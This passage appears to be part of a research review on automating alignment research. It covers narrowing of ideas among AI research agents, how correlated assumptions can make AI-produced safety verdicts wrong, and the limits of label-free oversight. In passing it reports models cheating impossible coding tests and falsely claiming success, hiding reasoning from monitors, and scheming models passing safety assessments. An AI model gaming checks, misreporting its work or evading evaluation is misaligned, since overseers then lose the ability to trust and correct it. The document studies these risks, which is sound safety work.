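Nine agents can search more widely than one only if they try different things. When Wen and colleagues ran a second team without assigned directions, its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This team's best PGR was almost triple the human baseline, but well below the 0.97 reached by the team with assigned directions. Claude also proposed mostly self-training when asked for many specific ideas in advance.

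The agents working on the ten failures converged on an even narrower range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Both follow the dominant approach in the literature.

To track this, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is 3 bits when all families are equally common and 0 when every method belongs to one family. For five agents that started from five different human ideas on jailbreaks, the entropy began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when they shared one idea. The difference vanished within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, the entropy was near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when 92% of methods come from one family and the rest from another.

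Much of the narrowing occurs before any agent receives a score. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models, all instructed to be original, to generate 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields. They measured breadth as the average distance between numerical representations of ideas on the same topic. The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than human papers, and mixing ideas from different models did not raise breadth to the human level.

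Communication between agents can add to this. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong et al., 2026) had groups of agents discuss research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas they produced. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the estimate only from about 3.1 to 3.3, and groups with denser communication converged sooner. But sharing results also saves work. When the AARs on sycophancy lost their forum, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%, though this was a single run.

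It is less clear how much narrowing hurts performance. Assigned directions helped in the weak-to-strong experiment, but it compared only one team of each kind. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, also found that agents built on the same language model tended to do better when they explored more widely. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no link between breadth and score on the ten failures, and the human starting points on jailbreaks gave no advantage. The results may differ because breadth matters more on an open problem than on one where the literature already contains a good method.

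Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner accepted only proposals that an AI judge found surprising, the winning methods scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks. In the audits, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Where the likeness to self-reward collapse ends

A team of agents converging on one idea looks a lot like a model that answers 1 to every problem. In both cases an existing preference grows stronger. The agents drifted towards methods that their models and the literature already favoured, much as the models that He and colleagues trained sharpened their initial answers. Both cases also involve a shared influence that pushes in one direction. In Ding's account of collapse, this is a bias common to all the problems, and among the agents it may be the leaderboard and forum they all read.

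However, the agents' rewards did not depend on agreement. Agents may try a popular idea more often, but its popularity cannot raise the PGR, which depends on correct labels. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the AARs switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation partway through, once it scored better. A model in self-reward collapse cannot correct course this way, because its reward favours only the majority answer. The agents' best scores, by contrast, kept rising as their ideas narrowed, although narrowing can make them miss better methods.

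The agents' weights also stayed the same, so a developer can recover the original range of ideas by starting a new team with different instructions. With a collapsed model, the developer has to restore an earlier saved version.

Both differences depend on how a developer runs the programme. If an AI grader that preferred familiar ideas replaced the correct labels, popular ideas would start to earn higher scores for being popular. Wen and colleagues also suggest training future AARs on the logs of earlier runs, including failures. That could teach them to avoid failed approaches, but if 98% of the logged attempts use one method, it could also build the preference for that method into their weights.

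## Combining AI-produced results into a safety verdict

A fixed measure can show that a method raised a score, but someone still has to decide what hundreds of such results mean for the next model. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents' success may not extend to open-ended research that people supervise badly, and the overall safety assessment depends on judgements that are also open-ended and badly supervised.

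The most formal type of assessment is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. An assessment can also be a risk report or one expert's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues want any assessment to be calibrated, meaning that if assessors gave each of 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

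### How honest research can lead to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a developer that, without sabotage by anyone, fails to align its next model but sincerely believes it has succeeded. They set aside the familiar worries that a scheming agent might sabotage the research, or that nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know it had failed.

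Individual results may be wrong because nobody can safely deploy an advanced model to test whether it is aligned. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave, and judge how much these reveal about the real model. If reviewers make the same mistake in that judgement as the researchers, they will not catch it.

The verdict can also be wrong when every individual result is right, because assessors may wrongly treat the uncertainties in those results as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all seem to show that a model is not scheming, and all assume the same theory of how models behave. One such theory is that training makes a model take on one of the characters it learned from human writing. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence that the model is not scheming.

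### Ten studies, one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues put no numbers on their example, but a few simple ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose a safe model would pass every study and an unsafe model would pass each one half the time. Each pass then favours "safe" by two to one. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if the odds were even at the start, the chance that the model is unsafe is

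1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, and that in this case any model would pass all ten studies. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

A safe model still passes every time, so the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.101 / (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%

This is about 90 times the figure for independent studies. More studies of the same kind barely reduce it.

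| Favourable studies | Independent | 10% chance that the shared assumption is false | 1% chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% | 1% |

A developer with ten favourable studies would gain almost nothing from ten more but a great deal from one experiment that made the assumption safer to rely on.

A perfect record can even be a bad sign. Suppose a safe model would pass each study 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A safe model is still twice as likely to pass each study, but it would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Ten passes out of ten suggest that any model would pass these studies. They raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 67%, and leave a 34% chance that the model is unsafe.

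Real dependencies are harder to find than this one. Three studies can depend on one another even when every pair looks unrelated. An assumption can also stop being true as models improve. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at the same time. Relying on a few key papers makes the dependencies simpler, but if an agent picks the papers, the verdict depends on the agent's choice.

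Existing proposals for supervising difficult work do not solve this problem. In AI debate, for instance, two systems argue about a claim, and a person needs to judge only the step that decides the argument. That works when the claim follows logically from its parts. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

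### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

People also share assumptions and overlook mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch, some much better supported than others.

| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are those they miss | Experiments with AI graders, but mostly reasoning where the reviewers are people |
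| AI makes mistakes unlike human ones | An imagined example, and measurements of models recognising their own writing |
| AI results have more causes in common | Measurements of errors that models share |
| There is too much research to review properly | Studies of people who over-rely on automation, and a recent incident at Anthropic |
| People may be unable to follow the arguments | Reasoning about future systems |

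The first reason applies even if training creates no new errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch the 90 obvious ones but miss the 10 subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' approval cuts the obvious errors to 5 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The reviewers now find 5 errors instead of 90, so they will probably trust the work more, even though they still miss 10.

There is plenty of evidence that models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They argue that this will change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

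The problem of volume has already appeared in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed those transcripts only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

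Errors will spread further once agents design the measures as well as improve the scores, because a flaw in a widely used measure affects every method that agents select with it, rather than just one study.

### When each model helps to certify the next

The staged plan also has a loop, because a model that passes its assessment then works on the next assessment. This loop resembles training on votes in some ways.

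| | A model trains on its own votes | Each model helps to certify the next |
|---|---|---|
| What feeds back | Votes change the weights that produce the next votes | An approved model runs studies, builds tests and makes training data for its successor |
| Why errors grow | Agreement earns reward | Later work builds on earlier mistakes |
| Number of rounds | Hundreds of training steps | A handful of model generations |
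| What could correct it | An answer key | Evidence that does not depend on the earlier model |
| When an error shows | At the next test with known answers | Possibly only after deployment |

The chain has no built-in reward for agreement, so a wrong verdict does not automatically strengthen itself as a wrong vote does. It also has far fewer rounds, with months between them in which people can look for mistakes. But an experimenter can test a model trained on votes against an answer key at any time, whereas a safe model and a model hiding its aims may both pass every safety test the assessors know how to set. They differ in how they behave when they have a real opportunity to do harm, which may not come until after deployment. By then, the wrongly approved model may have spent months working on the safety evidence for its successor.

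Developers have already built parts of this chain. In the experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training data, and Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5's solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* cites Anthropic's disclosure that staff, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists experience with earlier models as part of the evidence for its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

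Errors can also pass directly from one model's weights to the next model's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, describes how this might happen. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to leave its real reasons out. If a later model is first trained to imitate that reasoning, it could learn to do the same, and its assessors would have less evidence about whether it is safe.

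How a developer responds to a failed assessment also matters. Suppose half of all training recipes produce a scheming model. Safe models always pass the assessment, and scheming ones pass 20% of the time. The chance that a model that passes is scheming is then

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If the developer discards every model that fails and tries an unrelated recipe, the chance that a model that passes is scheming stays at 17%, however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead trains the failed model until it passes, the training may only teach it to pass, and in the worst case the chance returns to 50%. Participants in an online discussion of Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* disagreed about how much protection discarding gives, since adjusting recipes until one passes also optimises against the test, though more slowly. Repeated failures are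 also a warning, because if nine in ten recipes produced scheming models, a model that passed would have a 64% chance of scheming.

### Do small steps limit the damage?

Clymer proposes addressing accumulated errors by keeping each step small. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor works on only slightly harder tasks, so its good behaviour is more likely to carry over.

Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. If each generation has a 2% chance of a wrong verdict, the chance of at least one wrong verdict over ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Halving the step size doubles the number of generations to twenty, so if it also halves the risk per generation to 1%, the total risk is still about 18%. Smaller steps therefore reduce the total risk only if the risk per generation falls faster than the step size, or if later models repair earlier damage.

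Clymer hopes that several somewhat different models could watch one another for decline and correct it. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push but falls out after a hard one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar idea, the "Basin of Good Deference", a state in which AI systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. The essay puts the chance of managing the risks at above 90%, given a good start and roughly a month's lead over outside threats such as rival AI projects. However, it mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and it says that such a basin may be hard to reach or may not exist.

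Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Clymer that people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones have no sound starting point for the chain. If the judges of an essay contest always reward reassuring essays, an AI trained on their choices will learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that developers could train a model on the way careful people revise their views, rather than on the views they hold now, then let it continue that process for longer than any person could. This would help if people judge reasoning better than they judge conclusions, which is plausible but untested for questions like these.

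Another critic, Habryka, argued that a developer who removes the signs of deception usually can't tell whether the deception has gone too. Clymer agreed that progress here requires constant suspicion of one's own results. The ball-in-a-bowl picture also depends on being able to detect such problems, since a model can repair only the faults that it or its colleagues detect.

### Would people be fooled?

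Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the research that goes into a verdict, because most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have long judged fairly well. But he regards the safety case as partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and people have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work. He and Bowkis and colleagues largely agree about what is difficult. They differ more on how much they expect automating the empirical work first to help with the conceptual work.

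Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives another reason for confidence. The plan needs only a system as good as human researchers, and the overseers would be experts in the same field, so they could understand the system's work. This addresses the worry about incomprehensible arguments well, at least for early generations, but it addresses the worry about shared assumptions less well, since experts can fully understand a paper and still share its mistake. Leike also says that once models are beyond human understanding, aligning them will feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

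In a reply to the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online, one reader predicted that people would discount AI research rather than be misled by it. Millions of AI-written papers might then move opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones, so the harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

Discounting helps against careless work, but giving every study the same discount does not fix a shared error. In the ten-study example, an assessor could reach the right answer, a 9% chance that the model is unsafe, by treating each result as favouring "safe" by only 1.26 to 1. With 100 studies, the same discount would put that chance below one in a billion, when it should still be about 9%. The assessor needs to limit the combined weight of all the studies.

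Another reader compared the problem to the credit models that banks used before 2008. The mathematics was sound, but the banks had estimated how loans default together using data from years when house prices only rose. When prices fell, loans that had looked independent defaulted at the same time. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the framework that produced it.

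A reader who works on verifying physical AI systems thought the problem was narrower than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested and can verify the checker itself. This replaces part of a vague judgement with a number. The reader acknowledged that it does not address related evidence, and that the hardest remaining cases are systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

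AI reviewers could also do checks that people would never have time for, such as rerunning every experiment or tracing every claim to its data. Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts supports this reply as well as the worry about volume, since it found three incidents that staff reading by hand would probably have taken far longer to find. The search's weakness was in deciding where to look, and more AI reviewers would not have helped if they had all worked from the same incomplete list.

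### Checking the verdict before acting on it

To test reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent plant errors in a collection of papers and that another team look for them with AI assistance. The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, as well as 8 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers originally contained about 10, and about 2 remain. If reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, the papers contained 20, and 12 remain. The first estimate is probably too low, because real errors have already survived the agents' own checks and are therefore probably harder to find. Some of the planted errors should run through several papers, because a reviewer who reads papers one at a time may miss a false assumption that they all share.

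Independent repetition takes a lot of work, so assessors should use it on the items that most affect the verdict, which they can find by removing one item at a time and recalculating. In the example, removing any one of the ten studies leaves the chance that the model is unsafe at about 9%, while removing the doubt about the shared assumption lowers it to 0.1%. The team should therefore test the assumption by a different method rather than repeat the studies. Leike's suggestion that models replicate important results many times has the same limitation. Replication guards against lucky results, but every repetition may rest on the same assumption.

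Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers have proposed for tracking these links in real assessments. These are diagrams in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims and assumptions beneath it. To draw one, assessors must write down what each study assumes, although they cannot include an assumption that nobody has noticed. One participant in the online discussion had tried building software that displays shared assumptions and datasets next to each result, with a script to repeat the work in one click. It had not yet been useful enough to replace their normal way of working.

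People also need a body of evidence small enough to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent periodically run a few new studies, which they call a compactification, to capture the findings of a large collection of papers. A separate agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the original papers' conclusions, and its accuracy becomes the compactification's score. People could then check ten studies instead of a thousand. But the score measures how faithfully the new studies reflect the old ones, including their mistakes. If all the old papers share a false assumption, new studies that expose it could score worse than ones that repeat it. People should therefore choose some of the new experiments themselves, to try to prove the collection wrong.

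Before an agent helps write the verdict, the developer should test how well it combines related evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to forecast sets of events that tend to happen together. An agent that treated a hundred loans in one falling housing market as independent would do badly on such a test. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer suggests a broader test, in which a model is trained without any data from after 2020 and then checked on whether it makes good forecasts and discovers the main results of the following years. Neither test involves a model more capable than any yet built, but an agent that failed either one should not weigh the evidence for deployment.

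The last safeguard is a person or body that can reject the safety verdict. Outside reviewers already disagree with developers' assessments. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* made a similar complaint about a later model, partly because the AI judges in the alignment assessment were so similar to the model they were judging.

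Criticism of this kind improves the evidence, but a reviewer who can only advise cannot prevent a deployment. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that developers probably won't hold back a very capable model just because they cannot make a strong case for its safety. Competitors may be close behind, and a company under pressure can interpret the evidence in favour of deployment.

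Before the evidence is in, the developer therefore has to decide who can stop a launch. It would publish the highest risk it will accept and name someone who can block the launch, has access to the underlying data, and has no stake in the launch. If the reviewers ran out of time, the model would not be deployed. It also would not be used to help assess its successor, because a model used only inside the company can still pass on its errors.

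## How much effort to put into label-free oversight

Most safeguards on a safety verdict need people who can recognise a mistake when they see one. Label-free oversight tries to do without correct answers or human grades. A developer has to decide how much to invest in it, because the same researchers and computing time could go to four other kinds of work:

- making expert feedback go further, for example by fine-tuning an AI grader on experts' comments
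- building measurements that automated researchers can work against
- developing debate and other ways of breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check
- learning how training on easy tasks generalises to hard ones

Expert feedback and measurements already work where an expert or a machine can check the result, so label-free methods have little to add there. The choice is harder for judgements that nobody can check, because none of the five methods has been shown to work on those. Debate, for instance, suffers from the obfuscated arguments problem, which can make honesty intractably harder than deception in some debate games, according to the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

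### The case for label-free work

The main argument for working on label-free oversight is that once a model's work is beyond what people can judge, more human grades only repeat the same misjudgements. UK AISI gives the example of advice on experimental design, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment. It argues that keeping models honest on such tasks would require oversight methods that need no supervision.

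A second argument is that the model may already encode the right answer. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, including a great deal by people who were right and people who were wrong, and predicting both well requires some ability to tell them apart. Further training would then only have to bring out what the model has already learned, which researchers call elicitation.

The strongest evidence comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels that fit together well in the model's own view:

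1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions that this creates.
4. Keep the change if the whole set now scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.
5. Repeat until every example has a label, then fine-tune the model on the result.

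The score is

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model can predict each of four labels with 90% confidence from the other three. The sum is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.4. If it could predict each with only 60% confidence, the sum would be about −2.0, so the search prefers the first set.

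The rule forbids simple contradictions. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. Without the rule, the search could make every label easy to predict by giving every example the same one, which is the same loophole as answering 1 to every problem. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues removed the rule on a task that compares chat replies, the search gave every example the same label almost every time.

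With the rule in place, ICM came close to training on correct labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Which chat reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

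The blog task matters most for the argument that labels run out, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between replies with ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained the assistant against that reward model. A separate reward model that Anthropic used in production gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained from human labels. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

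A third argument comes from the weak-to-strong experiment. Wen and colleagues write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let developers bootstrap to problems whose results nobody can score. People could then act as the weak teacher and ask a stronger model which research plans are sound. The claim is reasonable, but developers could confirm that a solution was general only by testing it on problems that can be scored. The researchers' hand-tuned methods, which included a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, also all fell far short of training on correct labels for chat replies.

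### How later tests changed the picture

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM produced the gains. Much of the improvement came from showing the model a few examples of the task, even with random labels. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions raised that to between 83% and 100%.

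So nearly matching the results from correct labels was easier than it looked, because on these tasks a pretrained model mostly needs to learn what the question is. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by simply asking the model and about 78% using correct labels, which left little room for any method to improve the result.

One of the original tests also leaked information about the true labels. For the questions about misconceptions, the rule against contradictions grouped answers that had the same true label. If the model was sure that one answer in a group was false, the rule marked the others false as well, including any it was unsure about. The 90.9% result therefore depended partly on the true labels.

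Label-free methods also stopped matching correct labels when there was more data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points. Their label-free methods either gained less, in most cases nothing, or collapsed to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. Producing all the labels once, before training, avoided the collapse. Both findings are consistent with results for majority votes in mathematics, where large training sets bring on collapse and votes from a frozen model hold it off.

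Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, partly because they could not reproduce it. When they ran the original code and settings on chat replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required the correct labels, which would make ICM unnecessary.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues themselves built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They supposed that someone prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun. A developer that knew what it wanted would notice this failure. A failure is harder to notice when the method finds a consistent answer to a different question.

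In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested prompting methods and probes on datasets with three features that real oversight problems are likely to have.

Label-free methods can pick up on something more noticeable than the truth. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

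A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious commands as more suspicious than safe ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on labelled statements comparing the size of two numbers scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

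Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A good method would have been confident only about the maths, but all the methods were about as confident about the opinions.

Combining several label-free probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only in some cases. Some of the datasets were artificial, and the models were Llama 3.1, which is far behind current ones. A stronger model may represent truth more clearly, and ICM came closer to correct labels with a larger model. But a stronger model may also represent what people believe more clearly, which could make a label-free method more likely to find those beliefs instead of the truth.

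### The case against

Label-free signals can only work with what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from theory, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that produced the data. The paper argues that the method is semi-supervised when viewed as part of the whole training pipeline, because pretraining has already supplied the information. For a new question in alignment research, pretraining may have supplied only the field's current assumptions.

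A more serious objection is that a false belief can be just as coherent as a true one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 finished studies and wants to know which conclusions are sound. Human reviewers would judge 900 correctly and make the same kind of mistake on the other 100. Two sets of labels are free of contradictions, one giving the truth and the other giving what reviewers would say. If the model can predict each true label from the rest with 90% confidence and each reviewer's label with 95% confidence, the sums are

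truth: 1,000 × ln 0.90 ≈ −105

reviewers: 1,000 × ln 0.95 ≈ −51

The method selects the reviewers' labels, which are 90% accurate but wrong on all 100 studies where the developer needed help. The developer won't find these errors by checking the method against grades from the same reviewers, because it will score 100%.

That is also why success on labelled tests is such weak evidence that a label-free method tracks the truth. A test needs trusted answers, and people mostly have those where their own judgement is sound. In those cases the popular view is also the true one, so a method that follows either will pass. Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method could fail without anyone noticing. If a developer uses one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss, the developer may learn that the method is inadequate only after a catastrophe.

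Label-free training can also do harm. UK AISI notes that some consistency methods could make a model misaligned. This worry is realistic, because sycophancy usually increased in Africa and Mani's experiments.

Finally, research on label-free oversight may not need safety funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that developers could use the ability to oversee very capable systems not only for safety but also to build systems beyond what people can monitor. It warns against "safetywashing", which means citing safety benefits to justify research that has no net safety benefit. A method that makes models more accurate without labels saves any developer money, so developers have a commercial reason to fund it but much less reason to fund tests that show where it fails.

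These objections are stronger against relying on label-free methods than against studying them. The example of the 1,000 studies depends on reviewers being easier for the model to predict than the truth. Nobody knows how often this is true for research judgements, but researchers could find out.

### What experts and funders favour

No published estimate appears to compare the returns on label-free oversight with those on the alternatives. In the closest work, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of safety and security research from 1 to 5 on two questions: whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

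None of the 105 areas was label-free oversight, so the matches below are loose.

| Use of effort | Closest area in the survey | Score | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building measurements | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 17.4 | 14–15 |
| Understanding generalisation | How fine-tuning changes a pretrained model | 15.0 | 4–5 |
| Breaking up hard judgements | Debate | 14.4 | 10 |
| Label-free oversight | Eliciting latent knowledge | 13.8 | 8 |
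| Making expert feedback go further | Better elicitation mechanisms from humans | 13.2 | 9–10 |

Only the lead of measurements over the last three is large enough to take seriously. Experts also agreed more about measurements than about almost any other area. They rated eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) slightly more important than evaluation methodology but much harder to advance with $10 million. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback scored only 8.7. About nine in ten of the experts O'Brien and colleagues invited did not take part, and the survey closed in March 2025, three months before the ICM paper appeared.

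Bodies that set research priorities give label-free work little or no place. The Singapore Consensus discusses debate and giving weaker overseers more computing power, but its section on controlling highly capable systems does not mention training without labels. The core gap it identifies, that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems doing the overseeing, applies to any AI grader. It also lists oversight that stays reliable when people make systematic errors as a research frontier. Label-free methods could in principle help with that, but so could the other methods. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, put generalisation and scalable oversight first.

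UK AISI includes consistency training in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a grant programme, but points to earlier evidence that such methods often give no useful signal for training reward models. An AI grader of research would serve as a reward model. The agenda also covers debate and, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, new tests for oversight where expertise, cost or time limits what people can evaluate. UK AISI says the amount of detail on each topic mostly reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on, so it is not a guide to priority.

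The programme's first round gave £27 million to 60 projects (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). That is an average of £450,000 each, and the experiments that would help settle the question of label-free oversight should cost much less.

### What would justify more effort, or less

| Question | More effort if | Less effort if | Cheapest experiment |
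|---|---|---|---|
| Does the method add anything to asking the model directly? | It clearly beats a current model's reasoned answer | The two do equally well | Put the same few hundred questions to both |
| Can it correct mistakes that people share? | It finds the right answer where most non-experts choose the same wrong one | It repeats the non-experts' answer | Hide known answers from non-experts and see whether the method recovers them |
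| Does it follow the truth when something else is more noticeable? | Accuracy holds up | Labels follow the other feature | Run Canavan and colleagues' public datasets on a current model |
| Does it show when the model does not know? | Confidence drops on questions with no answer | Confidence stays high | Mix such questions into an ordinary test |
| Does it improve with more data? | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy levels off or collapses | Repeat one training run with 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000 examples |
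| Is it better value than experts? | It does as well as expert feedback that costs the same | A few hundred expert comments do better | Give both approaches the same budget on a task with hidden expert grades |

Asking the model directly should come first, since it takes an afternoon and could make the other label-free methods unnecessary. Most of the published gains were measured on pretrained models that answered without reasoning first. A current model that reasons before it answers may already give its best judgement when asked directly.

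The experiment with non-experts is the most informative. It needs questions that experts agree on and that most non-experts get wrong in the same way. Such questions are common in medicine and statistics. A developer could use 200 of them and another 200 that non-experts usually get right. The label-free method labels all 400 without seeing anyone's answers. Suppose it labels 85% of the second group correctly.

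| Accuracy where non-experts are wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 85% | The method follows what experts know |
| About 50% | It has no consistent view on these questions |
| About 15% | It follows popular opinion |

With 200 questions in each group, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these apart. If 20 non-experts each spend a minute on every question, they need about 133 hours in total. The computing takes far less time. Shrivastava and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples with one of their simple methods, while ICM took hours to label 256.

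Because the model has probably read the experts' textbooks, a good result would show only that the method prefers expert knowledge to popular error when both are in the training data. For many questions in alignment research, no text contains the right answer yet. A harder version of the test would use finished studies whose results the model has not seen, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest, but only those that surprised most researchers in the field. If the method predicted those results better than the researchers had, that would be the best evidence available for investing more. Such studies are rare, and a developer would have to collect them before knowing the method's predictions, so that it could not select the studies the method gets right.

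On the present evidence, label-free oversight deserves enough effort to run these tests, which a few researchers could probably do in a few months. Most of the remaining effort should go to measurements and expert feedback, since a developer can check whether they are working. Some should go to generalisation and debate, because they also target judgements that can't be checked, and could succeed where label-free methods fail. If a label-free method fails the test with non-experts on a current model, a developer should stop funding work that only improves the method's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

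If the method passes, the developer should first use it as a second opinion rather than as a reward. Suppose experts and the method both judge 1,000 studies and disagree on 80. The experts can recheck those 80 with less than a tenth of the original work. If they change their minds about 20, the method was worth using, and no one had to trust it. The developer should also recheck a random sample of the 920 studies where the experts and the method agreed, in case both made the same mistakes.
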